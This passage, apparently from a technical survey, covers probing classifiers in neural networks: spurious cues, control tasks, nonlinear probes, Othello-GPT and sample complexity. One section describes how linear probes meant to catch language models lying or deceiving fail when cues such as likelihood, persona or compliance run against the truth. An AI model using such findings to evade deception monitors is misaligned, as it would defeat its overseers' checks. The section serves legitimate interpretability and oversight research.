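Sometimes no balanced set exists. In the X-ray dataset that Izmailov and colleagues used, the label is a collapsed lung and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers knew of no picture of a healthy patient with a drain, so one of the four groups is empty. They fitted the new last layer on all the validation data without balancing.

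Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons, to find over 100 features in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe for politicians, for example, has politicians' names as positive examples, and what it finds depends on the negative examples. If these are other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party", separates the classes as well as a neuron for politicians. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to any person also separates the classes well, because few random words are names.

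The table shows this calculation for a set in which half the examples are politicians' names. The calculation assumes that each neuron responds exactly when its description applies, and that random words never concern people or politics.

| Negative examples | "Politician" neuron | "Political" neuron | "Person" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's names | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
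| Half other names, half political phrases that name nobody | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Only the mixed negatives separate the three, and even there a probe that reads the wrong feature scores 75%, well above chance. Limiting the probe to a few neurons doesn't help, because a probe that reads a single "political" neuron is within the limit.

A probe's errors can help to identify what it reads. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high recall with low precision may mean that the network represents something broader than the researcher intended, or that the neurons also respond to unrelated things. High precision with low recall may point to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French text. This works only if the test set includes examples that belong to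 the broader category but not to the intended one.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lists of possible cues are always incomplete, so it is useful to know how well a probe can perform using only unlisted cues. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured this in *Probing the Probes*, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings. They followed these steps for each kind of object.

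1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 pictures that contain the object and 50 that don't.
2. Run this probe on further pictures without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train a new probe that treats these 50 mistakes as positive examples.
4. Test both probes on the same balanced held-out pictures, 100 with the object and 100 without.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy. The probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%, although none of their training pictures contained the object. Chance is 50%, so they achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which occur in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

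Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable sign that a probe represents its concept, and that much of the ordinary probes' success comes from spurious correlations. The accuracy result supports the first conclusion. The second is less secure, because the selection of the pictures favours it. The pictures are the ordinary probe's own mistakes, so they score highly along its direction whatever that direction represents. If the probe for horses had found a genuine horse feature, its mistakes might be cows and donkeys that activate the feature weakly, and a probe trained on them would recover much of the same direction. The similarity of 0.62 is therefore consistent with both a genuine horse feature and a probe that reads fields and fences.

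### Why a probe uses other features even when it needn't

A probe can rely on other cues even when the core feature is enough to separate the classes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions deliberately chosen to favour the probe. They assumed that the representation splits cleanly into activations $z_c$ that depend on the probed feature and activations $z_o$ that depend on something else, and that $z_c$ alone separates the classes perfectly. Their probe is the maximum-margin classifier, which logistic regression without a penalty approaches on separable data with enough training.

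The argument starts from the best probe that uses only $z_c$. Let its weights have length one, and let $\gamma$ be its margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest examples. Suppose that among those closest examples $z_o$ also separates the classes, by at least $a>0$ along some direction. Now give the probe a small weight $\varepsilon$ on that direction and rescale the weights to length one. The margin at the closest examples becomes at least

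$$\frac{\gamma+\varepsilon a}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}\approx \gamma+\varepsilon a-\frac{\gamma\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

The gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the loss to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ increases the margin. Examples further from the boundary don't limit the margin when $\varepsilon$ is this small. The maximum-margin probe must therefore put some weight on $z_o$, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. If all the closest examples have the same $a$ and remain the closest, the best choice is $\varepsilon=a/\gamma$. If $a$ is half of $\gamma$, for example, the unrelated feature gets half as much weight as the real one.

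This condition is easy to meet because it concerns only the few examples nearest the boundary. A linear classifier can separate any set of points with any labels if their vectors are linearly independent, and a few dozen examples usually are when each is represented by thousands of activations. Balancing the groups doesn't prevent this. But the probe's extra weights may then fit coincidences in the small training set and act as noise on new data, whereas a real correlation would carry over.

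The lemma casts doubt on inferring the feature's direction from the probe's weights. A verdict that the feature is present is unaffected, because the lemma assumes that the feature is there and perfectly readable. Some methods try to delete a feature by fitting a probe for it and removing the component along the probe's direction from every representation. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender.

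Suppose the representation has one number for profession and one for gender, and a slanted gender probe has direction $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. Removing that direction turns two people with the same profession but different genders, $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, into $(-0.4,0.2)$ and $(2,-1)$. The classifier used the same value, 1, for both people before the removal, but now uses $-0.4$ for one and 2 for the other, so its prediction has come to depend on gender. In experiments on three text tasks and a synthetic one, Kumar and colleagues found that such removal destroyed more of the information for the main task as the correlation between the task and the deleted feature rose, until the classifier was guessing at random.

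### Probes for truth

Research on lie detection in language models shows how these errors combine in practice. Researchers want to use probes to determine from a model's activations whether a statement is true, or whether the model is lying. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) reported that probes for truth failed on negated statements. Negation is a hard test because "The Earth is not round" has nearly the same words and topic as "The Earth is round" but the opposite truth value. A probe that responds to familiar word combinations will treat the two alike.

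von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, all of them linear. They built three datasets in which a suspected cue runs against the truth.

- For likelihood, the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer to the next question more probable than the true one.
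- For persona belief, the prompt asks the model to play a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to express the belief.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers attribute this to the probes' training data, in which true answers also tended to be the likely and obedient ones. They then trained a linear probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. The earlier probes were also linear, so the main difference was the training data. This suggests that the models do represent something closer to truth, which the earlier probes missed, although the new probe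 could still rely on a cue that the three tests did not cover.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a philosophical reason to expect this trouble, which is that almost everything is correlated with something else. For example, a street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

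### Checks and their limits

Comparing a trained network with a matched baseline reveals features that were present before training. The two networks should have the same architecture and starting weights, and their probes should use the same balanced examples and procedure for choosing the penalty. The comparison requires the starting weights, and it has little power when the baseline score is already close to the maximum, as on Waterbirds. It also doesn't show whether the probe reads the core feature, because training may have strengthened a correlated cue instead.

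For that purpose, the baseline has to contain the cue. One example is the set of probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on mistakes. A horse probe that scores 81% is less impressive if 74% is possible without horses. Other baselines include a network trained only on the spurious feature, and conditional probing, which measures what a representation adds to information the researcher already has. Control tasks with random labels address a separate problem, that the probe may learn the answers by itself.

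Testing a probe on new data where the suspected cues are absent or reversed can show whether it relies on those cues. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes such a test for lie detectors. The researchers train probes on replies in which a model followed an instruction to deceive, then score them on three other kinds of lie. They also keep every training statement out of the test set, so a probe can't succeed by remembering which statements were lies. The data for such tests can be hard to find. Of the four language models in the study, only Llama had examples of all three other kinds of lie.

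If a probe succeeds on a new distribution, that rules out only cues that differ between the old and new data. A probe may also fail because the network represents the feature differently in the new setting, in which case another probe fitted there would find it. Von Klinski and colleagues cite evidence that language models' representations of truth depend on context and can drift during a conversation.

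Whether a probe passes may also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues asked three language models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by this definition, but someone who wanted to know what the model treats as true while in character might call it correct.

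Counterfactual pairs are inputs that differ in the core feature and as little else as possible. If the probe reads the feature, its output should change within a pair and stay the same when only the cue changes. Both checks are easy with Waterbirds, since one can paste a waterbird and a landbird onto the same lake, or the same bird onto a lake and a forest. Von Klinski and colleagues built similar pairs for text. In their original data, false answers always came with a character prompt and true answers with a neutral one, so a probe could score perfectly by reading the prompt. They therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, and many of the eight probes did particularly badly on these pairs.

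Kumar and colleagues point out that for most spurious or sensitive concepts, nobody knows which edit to the input would change the concept. There is no agreed way to rewrite a tweet as if its author had a different gender. An edit can also introduce other cues. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, placed true answers after a character prompt. The model had given those answers in its ordinary role, so it would probably rarely give them in character. A probe that fails on them may be reading the character's beliefs or responding to how unlikely the text is.

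## Nonlinear probes

The retraining tests described so far use a linear probe, which can miss a feature that the representation contains in full. A small neural network used as the probe can find such a feature, but it may also compute the feature by itself.

### A concept that a linear probe misses

Suppose a representation contains two activations, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the concept is their product, $c = ab$. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, since $c$ is $-1$ exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ. Either activation alone gives no information about $c$, because $c$ is $+1$ half the time whatever that activation's value.

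A linear probe computes a score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + w_0$ and answers "+1" when the score is positive. To be right every time, it needs positive scores for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and negative scores for $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. But

$$s(1,1)+s(-1,-1) = 2w_0 = s(1,-1)+s(-1,1),$$

so the same number would have to be positive and negative. A linear probe can get three of the four cases right at best, and logistic regression doesn't manage even that. When all its weights are zero, the slope of the loss depends only on the averages of $c$, $ca$ and $cb$. Since $a^2 = b^2 = 1$, these are the averages of $ab$, $b$ and $a$, which are all zero. The loss is convex, so this is its minimum, and the fitted probe gives every example a probability of one half.

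A network with two hidden units solves the problem exactly. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0,x)$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)-1 = |a+b|-1 = ab,$$

and the probe scores 100%.

The linear probe's failure shows that a last layer reading $a$ and $b$ could not use the concept, so refitting that layer won't help. The nonlinear probe's success shows that the information is still there, so a developer could put a small network on top of the frozen layers instead of retraining everything. The linear failure matters less if $a$ and $b$ are in an earlier layer, because the layers above it can compute their product.

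### When the probe computes the answer

The 100% score doesn't show that the network ever formed the product, because the probe would score the same if the network had only copied $a$ and $b$ from its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

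To measure that skill, they gave the probe a control task that it could learn only by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in its context, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task has these steps.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
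3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

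Adding a large hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the larger probe's accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences all made nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly did not.

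Nonlinear probes sometimes find more than linear ones. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. With every probe tuned for selectivity, the best nonlinear probe reached 92.8% accuracy, and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 91.0%. They suggest that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. The evidence is modest, since the nonlinear probe was also less selective (3.0 against 7.9).

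Selectivity can also show a difference between a trained network and an untrained baseline when their accuracies are nearly equal. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose context layers were untrained, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words, while the probe on the trained layer had to use other information.

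A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random control labels. A weakness of this measure is that control accuracy depends on how clearly the representation identifies each word as well as on the probe's strength. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, but the study's other tests contradicted this. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation contains nothing useful for predicting random labels, so that only the probe can explain high control accuracy.

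*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which argues for using the strongest probe available, objects to the control task itself. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The ideal probe for the task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task does not resemble natural language.

Barez and colleagues present control tasks as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among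 states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For Waterbirds, a comparable control would label each species "waterbird" or "landbird" at random. A probe that learned these random labels as well as the true ones could be memorizing the label of each species.

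### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over linear and nonlinear probes concerns a language model trained on a board game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. The transcripts listed the moves but not the board positions. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

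Li and colleagues then trained probes to determine from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, and on a copy of the network with random weights it was 27% to 29%. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7% at the best layer, but about 26% on the random network, hardly better than the linear probes. This comparison serves the same purpose as a control task. If the probes' hidden layer had been reconstructing the board from traces of the moves, it should also have clearly reduced the error on the random network, which preserves some of that information.

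Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent's.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
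|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The relabelling works because colour is a product, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on odd turns, when "mine" means black, and $-1$ on even turns. The colour is then $c = mt$. A direction that tracks $m$ indicates black on odd turns and white on even ones, so it gives no information about colour over a whole game. A linear probe fitted only on odd turns would read the colour almost perfectly, because $c = m$ on those turns.

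This also explains the 75%. According to Li and colleagues, about 53% of the squares are empty, and whether a square is occupied depends linearly on the list of moves. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would be correct on about 76% of squares.

Both groups checked that the network uses this information. They altered the activations so that one disc changed sides, then counted how many predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. Nanda and colleagues measured an average of 2.72 errors with no intervention, 0.12 with the earlier method, which adjusts the activations step by step using the nonlinear probe, and 0.10 when they simply added the linear probe's direction. Conversely, a feature can steer a model's behaviour even though probes cannot decode it.

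*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies for the relabelled probe, up to 99.5%, and finds that the probe works even in a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that models trained on moves learn to represent the board.

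A linear probe can thus fail because the researcher has labelled the concept differently from the way the network encodes it. The same could happen with a core feature. An image network might represent whether the bird matches its background, which is useful when 95% of the training pictures match. This feature is $m = cs$, where $c$ is the bird and $s$ is the background, as before. A linear probe for the bird on balanced data would then score at chance, even if the network also represented the background perfectly. Fitting one linear probe on the land pictures and another on the water pictures would reveal the feature, without any risk that a probe's hidden layer had computed it.

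### Refitting more than the last layer

Refitting more of the network also strengthens a probe. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted increasingly deep parts of their networks from scratch on balanced validation data. The weight counts in the table follow from the ResNet-50 architecture.

| Refitted part | Weights, roughly | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4,000 | 93.1% | 88.3% |
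| Last two layers | 1 million | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 4.5 million | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 23.5 million | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Each probe in the table can match the one above it by keeping the old weights in the extra layers, so with unlimited data the scores would not fall. They fall because about 500 balanced Waterbirds images, or about 700 CelebA portraits, are too few to determine millions of weights, and training finds a classifier that fits those images but fails on new ones. Even the linear probe overfits without the $\ell_1$ penalty, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

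The bottom row works as another kind of control, because none of the original network is left to test. Its score is 57.5 points below the last-layer score on Waterbirds but only 10.5 points below it on CelebA, probably because hair colour is easier to learn from a few hundred pictures than the difference between a gull and a sparrow.

The starting weights matter as well as their number. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 89.3% with only the balanced Waterbirds images when they tuned every layer from ImageNet weights. A strong probe can therefore score low on a good representation because it had too few examples or a poor starting point.

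### What pooling discards

In the tests on images so far, the probe reads the representation just before the last layer. In a ResNet-50 and many similar networks, that vector is an average. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each channel, one value per region of the image, and global average pooling replaces each grid with its mean:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u=1}^{H}\sum_{v=1}^{W} A_{j,u,v},$$

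where $A_{j,u,v}$ is the value of channel $j$ at row $u$ and column $v$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns.

Suppose a channel responds to both webbed feet and open water, and the grid has two positions, one on the bird and one on the background. A duck in a forest gives 4 and 0, and a sparrow over a lake gives 0 and 4. Both average to 2, so no probe, however powerful, can use this average to tell the two pictures apart, even though their grids differ. Other channels may still separate them, so pooling doesn't necessarily erase the feature, but it can make the feature harder to isolate.

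Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied this on images with a handwritten digit in the top half, the spurious feature, and a photograph of an object in the bottom half, the core feature. To measure how far a network's output depends on each half, they replaced one half with the same half of another image and recorded the size of the change, $E_{\text{core}}$ or $E_{\text{spu}}$. Their score is the average share that comes from the core half,

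$$\mathrm{CEP} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}\right]\times 100\%.$$

In the network trained on the correlated images, whole channels typically scored around 50%, which means they responded to both halves. Single positions within the same channel mostly scored close to 0% or 100%, so the two features were separate in the grid and averaging mixed them.

Chew and Wang then refitted different parts of the network on balanced data. In one version, they replaced the average with attention, a small module that computes a weight for each position from each image's activations, so that positions on the object can count more.

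| Refitted on balanced data | Share of the output's dependence on the core half |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9% |
| Last layer | 81.6% |
| Last layer and an added layer after the average | 83.0% |
| Last layer and the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Last layer and attention in place of the average | 95.2% |

A network trained on images without the correlation scored 95.6%. Adding a layer made the probe stronger but barely raised its score, whereas a probe that read the grid before averaging nearly closed the gap. So where in the network a probe reads can matter more than how strong the probe is. Chew and Wang report that attention also did better than last-layer retraining across six benchmarks.

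These percentages measure what the refitted classifier depends on, so the 81.6% for last-layer retraining doesn't prove that the averaged vector had lost the object. The test images also suit attention unusually well, since the core feature always occupies its own half. The attention module is also a stronger probe that can itself learn from balanced data. Fitting attention to an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the improvement comes from the module.

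### Which nonlinear probes to use

Researchers usually choose a nonlinear probe by habit, most often a network with one hidden layer. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice from a principle. Two networks can produce identical outputs while their hidden activations differ. If the last layers have no bias terms, identical outputs mean that

$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x)$$

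for every input $x$, where $\gamma(x)$ and $\gamma_*(x)$ are the two representations and $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$ the last layers' weights. Lee and Kondor prove that one representation is then an invertible linear transformation of the other, provided that the weight matrices have full rank and the representations span the whole space. Bias terms also allow a constant shift. A claim about what a network represents should not depend on which of these equivalent versions a researcher happens to probe, so whatever score a probe family can produce on one version, it should be able to produce on the other.

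To keep the probe simple, Lee and Kondor also require the available score functions to form a finite-dimensional vector space. They prove that only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet both conditions. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree-2 probes add products such as $ab$.

A full degree-2 probe on a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations has about 2.1 million coefficients, far too many for 500 images. Lee and Kondor therefore use a restricted form. Its simplest version adds one product of two linear functions to an ordinary linear probe:

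$$f(h) = \alpha\,(v_1^\top h + b_1)(v_2^\top h + b_2) + w^\top h + b_0.$$

The restricted probe, which is built from products of two linear functions, needs about 6,000 weights. It can represent the XOR concept with one product, where $v_1$ picks out $a$ and $v_2$ picks out $b$. One product is still enough if the network stores $p = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (a-b)/\sqrt2$ instead of $a$ and $b$. The concept then becomes $(p^2-q^2)/2$, which equals $(p+q)(p-q)/2$, whereas a probe limited to a single term such as $pq$ can't express it. On a task that involves agreement between tokens, the restricted probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of the Pythia language models.

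The theorem is only a limited argument against small neural networks. A probe with one hidden layer and bias terms can also handle a change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the transformation. It fails only the vector-space requirement, since adding two such networks gives a wider one. The restricted degree-2 probe fails the same requirement, because the sum of two such probes generally contains two products. The main reasons to prefer the polynomial are therefore that it adds few weights and makes the kind of nonlinearity explicit. The equivalence result also applies only to the layer before the output.

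### How often linear probes fall short

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares the AUROC of a linear probe with that of a small neural network on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each concept had 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. Agarwal counted a concept as nonlinear if the small network's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher than the linear probe's. Six concepts met this criterion in Llama and Gemma: toxicity, deference, frustration, film-review sentiment, legal formality and the density of negations. In Mistral, sentiment fell just short, with a gap of 0.027. For the other 11 concepts, the linear probe did about as well as the small network or better.

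Two of the six, legal formality and negation density, are doubtful. Agarwal also lists them among five concepts for which the neural network did worse than the linear probe, by 0.008 to 0.18, and both statements can't be true of the same model. Both probes were near chance on all five, and Agarwal concludes that the representations lack the information. But the network overfit its 1,400 passages, so its failure doesn't rule out a nonlinear encoding. Pooling may also explain the poor results. Agarwal made the negative passages for these concepts by removing or replacing a few marker words, and the probes read an average over 300 to 500 tokens, which dilutes such a small difference.

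Gaps of this size also need to be measured over several training runs. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *DIRECTPROBE* that the accuracy of a single type of classifier could vary by about 8% between runs. They proposed a test that doesn't train a classifier. It starts with each example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the nearest clusters with the same label, as long as the merged cluster doesn't overlap one with a different label. If the final number of clusters equals the number of labels, a linear classifier can separate the training examples.

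With 17 part-of-speech tags, four of five language models gave exactly 17 clusters. RoBERTa-large gave 1,487, and Zhou and Srikumar classify its representation as nonlinear. But a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so a few hard-to-separate examples can inflate the count. The test also relies on training data, which a linear classifier can separate by chance when there are few examples.

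Many researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Published counterexamples contradict the strong version. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because evidence about one feature or model is only weak evidence about another. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset, and they cite the relabelled Othello board as an example.

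They also point out that the theoretical arguments for linear features cover only the last layer and give no assurance for earlier ones.

A linear probe can still work on some nonlinear arrangements. If the seven days lie in order on a circle, a straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring days, so a linear probe can tell the weekend from the working week. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because no straight line puts only those three on one side.

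## How many balanced examples a probe needs

The score of any probe, linear or nonlinear, depends on how many labelled examples it trained on. Suppose a probe can reach 95% accuracy on balanced data from either of two representations, but needs 50 pictures for the first and 50,000 for the second. The bird is clearly easier to extract from the first, and counting the examples needed measures that difference, which the final accuracies don't show.

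### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, gave this count an exact definition. Let $\phi$ be the part of the network that computes the representation, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the probing procedure, meaning the type of probe together with its penalty and training method. The expected loss with $n$ labelled examples is

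$$L(\mathcal{A}_\phi,n)=\mathbb{E}_{D_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[-\log \hat p_{D_n}(Y\mid\phi(X))\big],$$

where $\hat p_{D_n}$ is the probe that $\mathcal{A}$ fits to a random training set $D_n$. The inner average runs over new examples and the outer one over training sets, so a single lucky draw can't decide the result. When the probe is for a core feature, the training examples and the new ones should both come from balanced data.

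A plot of this loss against $n$ is the loss-data curve. Training a probe on all the available data and reporting its score measures one point on the curve. Description length corresponds to the area under it. To get the sample complexity, one instead fixes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and finds the smallest number of examples that meets it:

$$n_\varepsilon(\phi)=\min\{\,n : L(\mathcal{A}_\phi,n)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

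Accuracy can replace the loss, as can any other score that improves with more data, such as worst-group accuracy for a core feature. If the tolerance is stricter than the representation allows, no number of examples is enough and the count is infinite.

In practice the measurement has four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance, a probing procedure and a range of values for $n$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
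2. For each $n$, draw several training sets, fit a probe to each and average their losses on held-out examples.
3. Find the first interval in which the average falls below the tolerance.
4. Repeat the search inside that interval with more closely spaced values.

If the curve never falls below the tolerance, the probe needs more examples than are available. Only the probe has to be trained each time, so Whitney and colleagues could build a curve in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

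The search assumes that more data never makes the probe worse. Least-squares probes without a penalty are a known exception, because their test error can rise as $n$ approaches the number of activations and then fall again. The estimates are also rough. Whitney and colleagues prove that a version of the search gives a reliable upper bound, but their formula requires about 1,340 independent training sets at each size for a tolerance of 0.1, two rounds of narrowing and 95% confidence. Their experiments used four or eight random subsets of a single dataset.

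### When a noisy copy of the label wins

One point on the curve can give the wrong ranking of two representations. Whitney and colleagues show this with an input $x$ made of $d$ random bits. The label is the parity of a fixed but unknown subset of the bits, so it is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones. If the vector $s$ marks the subset, then

$$y=\langle x,s\rangle \bmod 2.$$

One representation is a single bit that copies the label but is wrong with probability $\alpha$. The other is the raw input.

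With the noisy copy, a probe that repeats the bit has accuracy $1-\alpha$ whatever the number of examples, and nothing can improve on that. With the raw input, every example supplies one linear equation, modulo 2, for the $d$ unknown entries of $s$. Once there are $d$ independent equations, Gaussian elimination recovers $s$ and the accuracy is 100%. With only $k<d$ independent equations, the probe knows the label of a new input only if that input is a combination of the ones it has seen, which happens with probability $2^{k-d}$. Otherwise it has to guess, so its accuracy is

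$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,2^{\,k-d}.$$

Let $d$ be 100 and $\alpha$ be 0.1. A probe on the noisy copy can reach 90% accuracy at any dataset size. A probe on the raw input can reach about 50% with 90 examples and essentially 100% with 110. Comparing the two with 50 examples therefore favors the noisy copy, while comparing them with 200 favors the raw input. Sample complexity does not depend on the dataset size in this way. To reach 95% accuracy, a probe on the raw input needs about 100 examples, while a probe on the noisy copy cannot reach it with any number.

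The figure of 100 also depends on the probe, because ordinary probes don't perform Gaussian elimination modulo 2. If the subset contains at least two bits, the label is an exclusive-or, and a linear probe such as logistic regression on the raw bits stays at chance however many examples it gets.

### Digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They trained probes with two hidden layers to recognise MNIST digits from three representations: the activations of a small network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, the raw pixels, and an eight-number code from a network trained to compress and regenerate digits.

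| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Eight-number code | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The eight-number code was the best representation at 60 examples and the worst at 31,936. With only eight inputs, the probe has little irrelevant detail to overfit, but the code has presumably lost some of the information that distinguishes the digits.

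The last column gives the first sample size tested at which the loss met the tolerance. Each size was about 1.57 times the one before, so the network trained on photographs first met the tolerance somewhere between 2,170 and 3,395 examples, and the pixels between 20,400 and 31,936. Training on photographs therefore cut the number of labelled digits needed by a factor of between 6 and 15, and the ratio of 9.4 in the table is only approximate.

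The researchers then predicted parts of speech from each of the three layers of ELMo. With 461 examples, the losses were 0.75 for the lowest layer, 0.74 for the middle one and 0.87 for the top one. With 474,838 examples, they were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. The middle and top layers had almost the same loss at the larger size, but the middle layer reached a loss of 0.1 with 237,967 examples, while the top layer needed all 474,838 and the lowest layer never reached it.

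### A calculation with Gaussian activations

A simple model shows what determines the count. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the representation have $d$ activations, of which only the first carries the core feature:

$$h=(\mu y,0,\dots,0)+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d).$$

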